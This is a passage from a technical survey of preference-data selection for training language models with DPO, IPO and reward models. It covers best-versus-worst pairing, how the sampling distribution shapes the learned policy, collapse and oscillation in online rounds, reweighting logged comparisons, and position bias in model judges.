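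The two sets of results would be compatible if Pan and colleagues' weaker winners were worse than the starting model's own answers, but neither paper tests this. The benchmark doesn't explain the disagreement, because the weak Qwen pairs also beat Tülu 3's data on AlpacaEval, by 36.1 to 32.8. The safer conclusion is that DPO needs both a winner about as good as the current model and a visible contrast between winner and loser. That fits the results in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where double Thompson sampling mostly paired excellent responses with each other and did poorly with DPO.

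### Best against worst

The most common way to get a good winner and a clear contrast is to generate N responses, score each one, and pair the best with the worst. The next table compares this with a random pair, assuming that the candidates' rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the scores are correct. The last column shows how far the better response's reward is above the average candidate's.

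| Pair | Average gap | Worse response wins | p(1 − p) | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1 | 24% | 0.18 | +0.6 |
| Best and worst of 5 | 2.3 | 9% | 0.08 | +1.2 |
| Best and worst of 16 | 3.5 | 3% | 0.03 | +1.8 |
| Best and worst of 200 | 5.5 | 0.4% | 0.004 | +2.7 |

As N grows, the winning responses improve and the labels become more reliable, but a rater's choice becomes predictable. If the scores are right, paying someone to compare the best and worst of 200 responses would waste money. The method makes more sense when the reward model supplies the labels.

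Pairing the highest- and lowest-reward responses does not produce the best training data. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the number of responses sampled per prompt from 5 to 200 for four models and found that DPO on the best and worst responses stopped improving or got worse. They then tried 21 ways of pairing responses from different points in the reward distribution. Training usually worked best when the rejected response was about two standard deviations below the mean, whereas the worst of 200 is typically 2.7 below. For one Llama model, pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean scored 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, about 3 points more than pairing the best and worst. Pairing two good responses, at two and one standard deviations above the mean, scored only 34.6%.

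Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the most extreme pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best results. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) suggests that reward models may have a similar problem, learning simple and unreliable cues from pairs with very large differences. For example, if the worst response is always garbled, a model can identify the better response just by detecting garbled text.

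Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all N responses as the winner and the worst of five random ones as the loser. On a bell curve, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the loser's exact position can't matter much. Pan and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. For DPO, most of the benefit of searching through many candidates seems to come from finding a better winner, and the loser can be fairly random.

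How much a better winner helps may also depend on the stage of training. Kim, Bai and colleagues studied a simple model in which each response is a number and the policy samples numbers around its current guess. They compared pairs of two ordinary samples with pairs of one ordinary sample and the best of K. When K is very large, the best-of-K pair provides about five times as much information if the guess is three standard deviations from the target, but only half as much if the guess is already correct, because the best response is then almost the same as the policy's average one. In their language-model test, replacing the winners with the best of several samples gave a 52.7% win rate over DPO on the original data, and a second round raised this to 58.6%.

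### Data for a reward model and data for a policy

The table below shows roughly how common selection rules trade the four kinds of quality against one another.

| Rule | Information | Coverage | Label reliability | Winner's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sampling | Low if responses are alike | Mostly common responses | Mixed | Ordinary |
| Top two by predicted reward | Low if responses are alike | Narrow | Low | High |
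| Double Thompson sampling | High while the leaders are uncertain | Likely winners | Low | High |
| Variance-maximising selection | High if the ensemble is good | Broad, including poor responses | Mixed | Mixed |
| D-optimal design | High if the features are good | Broad | Mixed | Mixed |
| Best against worst | Low | Extremes only | High | High |

The best trade-off depends on what the data will train. A reward model isn't trained to imitate the winning response, so a comparison between two poor responses can still be useful. The model has to score poor responses accurately because the policy will produce some during training and will learn to produce more like any that the model overrates. It also has to rank good responses against one another, and pairs of the best and worst responses teach it little about that. Information and coverage therefore matter most for reward model data, and the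 results from Shen and colleagues support choosing pairs on that basis.

DPO uses each pair both as evidence about preferences and as an example to learn from, so it benefits more than reward model training does from pairs with a good preferred response and a clear contrast. This may be why InfoMax pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback* were at least as good as random ones for training a reward model but worse for DPO.

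A system with a separate reward model can send raters the informative pairs and train the policy on high-contrast pairs, which it builds from the reward model's scores without further labels. Asghari and colleagues largely follow this approach. They train their policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen responses, but also on the pairs that raters see.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the reward model often overrates the top-scoring response. If the model's errors vary as much as the true rewards, it overrates the top-scoring response of 16 by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the top-scoring response of 200 by about 1.9. Raters can catch these errors if they sometimes compare the top-scoring response with an ordinary one.

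## Feedback loops and the reuse of collected comparisons

Under certain conditions, every selection rule would lead to the same policy given unlimited data, and the choice of rule would affect only how quickly training gets there. When those conditions fail, the rule also affects which responses the trained policy prefers. If the program then trains on its own policy's responses, each round changes the comparisons for the next.

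### When the rule changes the answer

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from unlimited data. Apart from constants, it minimises

sum over pairs of (how often the program shows the pair) × KL(true preference ‖ predicted preference).

If some set of rewards predicts every pair correctly, all the KL terms can reach zero together, so how often each pair is shown doesn't matter as long as the comparisons link all the responses. Comparing A with B and B with C reveals the reward gap between A and C, but comparing A with B and C with D does not. If no set of rewards fits every pair, the fit gives more weight to the pairs that the program shows more often.

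Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that DPO's ideal solution is the same for every sampling distribution that covers all the responses if and only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Their main subject is identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. For each comparison, its loss is

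(log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] − 1/(2β))².

IPO therefore pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, whereas DPO always favours a larger gap. With unlimited data, minimising this loss is the same as maximising the policy's chance of beating a response from the sampling distribution μ, minus the KL penalty. The earlier proof for KL-regularised rewards then applies, with a win rate w in place of the reward:

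π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(w(y)/β) / Z, where w(y) = Σ μ(y′) × P(y preferred to y′).

Suppose raters prefer response 1 to each of responses 2 and 3 in 51% of comparisons, and prefer response 2 to response 3 in 99%. Response 1 might be a poem that divides raters whatever the alternative, while 2 and 3 are nearly identical plain explanations, but 3 contains an obvious mistake. No Bradley-Terry rewards fit these preferences, because responses 2 and 3 would need equal rewards to do equally well against 1, yet raters almost always prefer 2 to 3. The table assumes that β = 0.1 and that the reference policy produces all three responses equally often.

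| Response | Win rate, uniform sampling | Trained policy | Win rate, response 3 sampled 1% of the time | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.507 | 17% | 0.505 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.660 | 80% | 0.500 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 3% | 0.253 | 4% |

Under uniform sampling, response 2 ranks first because a third of its opponents are response 3, which it nearly always beats. That advantage shrinks as response 3 becomes rarer, and response 1 ranks first once response 3's share falls below about 2%. DPO's ranking changes at the same point because its fitted rewards have to reproduce each response's average win rate, and so put the responses in the same order.

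Response 1 narrowly beats both alternatives, while response 2 wins more often on average, so neither answer is obviously wrong. The developer's choice of sampling distribution determines which one is favoured, even if the developer never thought about it.

Chen and colleagues proved that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that a response that beats all the others will be ranked first. For any particular set of preferences with such a winner, however, a distribution that samples the winner almost every time will rank it first, because the winner ties with itself and every other response loses to it. Using this distribution requires already knowing the winner, although sampling from a policy as it improves may bring the samples closer to this distribution.

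Some recipes let the choice of responses determine the reward completely. If every chosen response comes from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model, as in one of the *Olmo 3* datasets, the result of Pukdee and colleagues gives a fitted reward of

r(y) = log[p_strong(y) / p_weak(y)].

A response that the strong model writes 3% of the time and the weak model 1% of the time gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.1. The Bradley-Terry model fits this data perfectly, but the reward measures how the two models differ, which may not match what people want.

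### Training on the policy's own responses

Online training makes the sampling distribution depend on the policy. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and −3, and the reference policy produces the worst one 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. In the first round of IPO with β = 0.1, the two better responses are mostly compared with the worst one and nearly always win. Their win rates differ by only 0.03, so the new policy produces the best response 1.4 times as often as the second best.

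The new policy seldom writes the bad response, so the next round mostly compares the two good ones with each other. The ratio then rises to about 9, although nobody's preferences have changed. With DPO and the same fixed reference, the ratio would not change between rounds, because these preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Chen and colleagues use two settings to describe repeated training. The share of sampled responses that come from the current policy is λ, and the rest come from a fixed source. The second setting, α, controls how closely the reference policy follows the current one. At α = 0 the reference never changes, and at α = 1 each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. One round of IPO is then

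log π_next = α log π_now + (1 − α) log π_ref + w/β + constant.

If the policy settles down, π_next equals π_now, and rearranging gives

log π = log π_ref + w / [β(1 − α)] + constant.

Letting the reference follow the policy therefore has the same long-run effect as reducing the penalty weight from β to β(1 − α). Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of two responses that the original reference produces equally often. With β = 0.1 and a fixed reference, the policy eventually produces the preferred response 73% of the time. This rises to 88% with α = 0.5 and to more than 99.99% with α = 0.9. With α = 1, the policy never settles, because of the compounding that Kim, Yun and colleagues pointed out.

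Chen and colleagues proved that this collapse happens whenever the responses can be ranked so that each does at least as well as the next against every opponent and better against at least one. This may partly explain why models lose variety in preference training. Adding responses from a fixed source does not reliably prevent the collapse. In the 60% example it makes no difference, because the gap between the two win rates is 0.1 whatever the program samples.

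Circular preferences cause oscillation instead. Suppose three responses behave like rock, paper and scissors, and each beats the next with probability ½ + a. If the policy mostly writes rock, paper wins most comparisons, so the next policy writes more paper, which then helps scissors. When the fixed source and the original reference are both an even mix of the three, a policy that starts near that mix moves away from it and keeps oscillating if

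α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1.

If each winner gets 70% of the votes, a is 0.2. With β = 0.1 and all the responses coming from the current policy, the second term is 1.33, so the policy oscillates even with a fixed reference. Taking half the responses from the fixed source reduces the term to 0.33, which makes the even mix stable against small disturbances if α is below about 0.8. With α = 1, any sampling from the current policy causes oscillation.

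The paper also gives a condition that guarantees stability from any starting point:

α + λ‖A‖ / (2β) < 1.

A is the table of win probabilities with ½ subtracted from each entry, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This condition is very conservative. In the example with half the responses from the fixed source, it requires α to be below 0.13. If all the responses came from the current policy, the paper's general bound on ‖A‖ for 16 responses with unknown preferences would require β above 3.75, even with a fixed reference. Such a strong penalty would leave the policy almost unchanged.

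Chen and colleagues tested the equations on 7,497 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses. They took four responses to each prompt. For each pair of responses, they picked one of five qualities at random, such as correctness or verbosity, and converted the difference in scores into a win probability. This produced 4,924 sets of preferences with a consistent order and 118 with cycles. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, a larger α or a smaller β made the oscillations larger on average in the cyclic sets and moved variety closer to zero in the ordered ones. Simulations of DPO gave similar results.

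The experiments did not involve training a language model, so they show how the equations behave with realistic scores but not how often real training fails. Cycles appeared in under 2% of the prompts, even though judging each pair on a different quality makes cycles more likely, so collapse looks like the more common danger.

### Reusing comparisons from another rule

A developer may want to know what would have happened under a different selection rule without paying for new comparisons. Random selection makes this possible if the program records how likely it was to choose each pair. The developer multiplies each result by

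weight = probability under the new rule / probability under the old rule

and averages the products. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. It corrects for the pairs that the old rule showed too often or too rarely.

Suppose A is a chatbot's usual response, and the program compares it with one of two challengers. B beats A 55% of the time, and C beats A 73% of the time. The old rule shows B in 90% of comparisons and C in 10%, while the new rule would do the reverse. Challengers won 57% of the old comparisons, but they would win 71% under the new rule. The weights are 1/9 for comparisons with B and 9 for those with C, and the weighted average is correct:

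0.9 × 0.55 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 0.73 × 9 = 0.71.

However, the estimate is much noisier, because a few heavily weighted results dominate it. The next table shows how the noise depends on the old rule.

| How often the old rule shows C | Weight for C | Average estimate | Old comparisons needed to match one new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 71% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 9 | 71% | 26 |
| 1% | 90 | 71% | 290 |
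| Never | Undefined | 5.5% | No number is enough |

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of comparisons cuts the 26 to about 8 and introduces only a small bias in large samples. It doesn't correct the last row, where it would give 55%, the win rate of B alone.

In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) proved that the missing amount equals the expected reward from options that the old rule never chose. However much data the old rule collects, the weighted average in effect scores these options as zero, which can also make them look too good. If rewards run from −1 to 0, zero is the best possible score. A program could then choose a policy with a true average of −0.7 over one with −0.1, because 60% of the worse policy's choices are untried options.

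Researchers have studied three remedies for untried options: banning them, predicting their rewards, and limiting how often the new policy can choose them. The third worked particularly well. However, *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that such methods can't handle completely deterministic data collection.

Variance-maximising selection has this problem because it gives 119 of the 120 possible pairs of sixteen candidates a probability of zero. If the program picked a random pair 10% of the time, every pair would have a probability of at least 1 in 1,200. The data would then be reusable in principle, but some weights could be as high as 1,200. Boltzmann selection has a formula for the probabilities, whereas a program using double Thompson sampling would usually have to estimate them by repeating its random draws.

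The developer also faces a trade-off between useful records and a good service. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to choose the old rule so that later estimates are reliable, while tracking the quality of what users see in the meantime. Some businesses can't randomise at all. In the online advertising auctions that *Breaking Determinism* (2025) examines, the highest bidder always wins, so the records don't show how users would have responded to the other advertisements.

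If the language model changes as well as the selection rule, the weights must also include the ratio of the response's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so if the new model makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, it exceeds 17,000.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapted the method to pairs of responses from a reference policy. They estimate how often a new policy would beat the reference by weighting each response by π(y)/π_ref(y) and averaging half the winner's weight over all comparisons. Their less noisy version starts from a preference model's predictions and uses the weighted comparisons only to correct the model's errors. This version converges to the right answer if either the preference model or the reference probabilities are correct.

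In a test on film reviews, one or both of these inputs were deliberately made wrong, and the error stayed large only when both were wrong. The training method limits extreme weights, which reduces noise but can add bias. The theory still assumes that the reference policy can produce any response the new policy might produce.

Weighting can also change what a model learns. In the example with win rates of 51% and 99%, a developer who had sampled response 3 only 1% of the time could give comparisons involving it a weight of about 22. Training would then work as if sampling had been uniform, and response 2 would rank first again. A reward model whose assumptions hold does not need these weights, so deterministically selected pairs can still be good training data.

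### Learning from deterministic records

Commercial translation systems usually show only the most probable translation. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, found that records of users' reactions to such translations can sometimes help improve the system, even though the argument above implies that they would be useless.

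The experiment adapted a German-to-English translation system, trained on other kinds of text, to TED talks. For each sentence, the system recorded one translation and a simulated user score based on its similarity to a human translation. Training on the deterministic records raised the system's BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by 2.02 points, compared with 2.09 for records of randomly sampled translations. A system trained on the human translations themselves gained 2.82 points.

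The team's explanation is that the same phrase occurs in many sentences, and the system, although its rule is fixed, translates the phrase differently depending on the words around it. The records therefore contain several translations of a phrase, even though they contain only one translation of each sentence.

The gain also depended on the training method. The simplest objective has a useless solution, which is to give every recorded translation a probability of 1, including the bad ones. To avoid this, the team made the recorded translations share a fixed total of probability, so that raising one lowered the others, and added a model that predicted scores for unrecorded translations. The first change alone produced a gain of only 0.67 points.

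This is good evidence that deterministic records can help improve a system, but not that they can be used to measure its performance. To measure performance, Lawrence and colleagues used separate records of randomly sampled translations, and their average estimates were still off by 1 to 8 BLEU points. Each translation also had its own detailed score, which is more informative than a win or a loss.

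The same explanation probably applies to chatbots, which would help explain why deterministic pair selection worked for Asghari and colleagues. But varied prompts can't reveal the value of a style of response that the program never shows.

A follow-up from the same year, *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, 2017), treats the problem as only partly solved. It analyses useless solutions under both random and deterministic collection, and still describes using these methods on deterministic records as theoretically questionable.

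Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, use the randomness in users' clicks when the ranking itself has none. Three items have six possible rankings, and a deterministic search engine shows only one, so the usual weights are undefined for the other five. But users may click any of the three items, so the method bases its weights on click probabilities instead. It assumes that an item's value after a click doesn't depend on the other items. The method would not recover a missing pair in preference learning, because a rater can't choose a response that isn't on the screen.

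### Random presentation order

Even when a deterministic rule picks the pair, the program can randomise which response appears first. Otherwise, a rater's bias towards one position can create another feedback loop. If the program always put the response with the higher predicted reward first, the 0.3-point bias in the earlier example would let that response beat an equally good one 57% of the time, which would seem to confirm the program's arbitrary ranking. With a random order, each response gets the advantage half the time and wins half the comparisons.

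Randomising the order of responses turns position bias into noise, but a strong bias still distorts the results. If the true reward gap is 1 and the bias is small, the better response might win 79% of the time in the favoured position and 67% in the other. The average is 72.7%, almost the same as the 73.1% without bias. With a bias of 2 points, the average falls to 61%, so the gap appears to be 0.45. Adding a position term to the Bradley-Terry formula can correct this, and random order lets the program estimate that term separately from response quality.

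The size of position bias varies greatly between model judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three models on 1,120 pairs of answers, presenting each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs, a small Qwen3 model on 44% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 76%. Some of these inconsistencies may be due to random variation rather than a preference for one position.

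The direction of the bias can also change between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the response shown first on 21 of 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model favoured the one shown second. Among 329 cases where the order affected its answer, it chose whichever summary came second in 273 and whichever came first in 27. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

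Newer models can also be influenced by the order of responses. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on responses containing advertising, and all but GPT-5.4 showed a clear order preference in at least one of two conditions. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) randomised the order even though it found only a small position effect. When its judges ranked five responses, each position produced the winner between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with 20% if position had no effect.

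The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that model judges' position bias is greatest when the two responses are close in quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* finds a similar pattern in people. Randomising the order of responses is therefore especially important for rules that select near-ties.

A program can show a model judge each pair of responses in both orders and average the verdicts, which balances the order bias within each pair but doubles the number of queries. Human judges may remember their first answer, so choosing one order at random is more practical for them.
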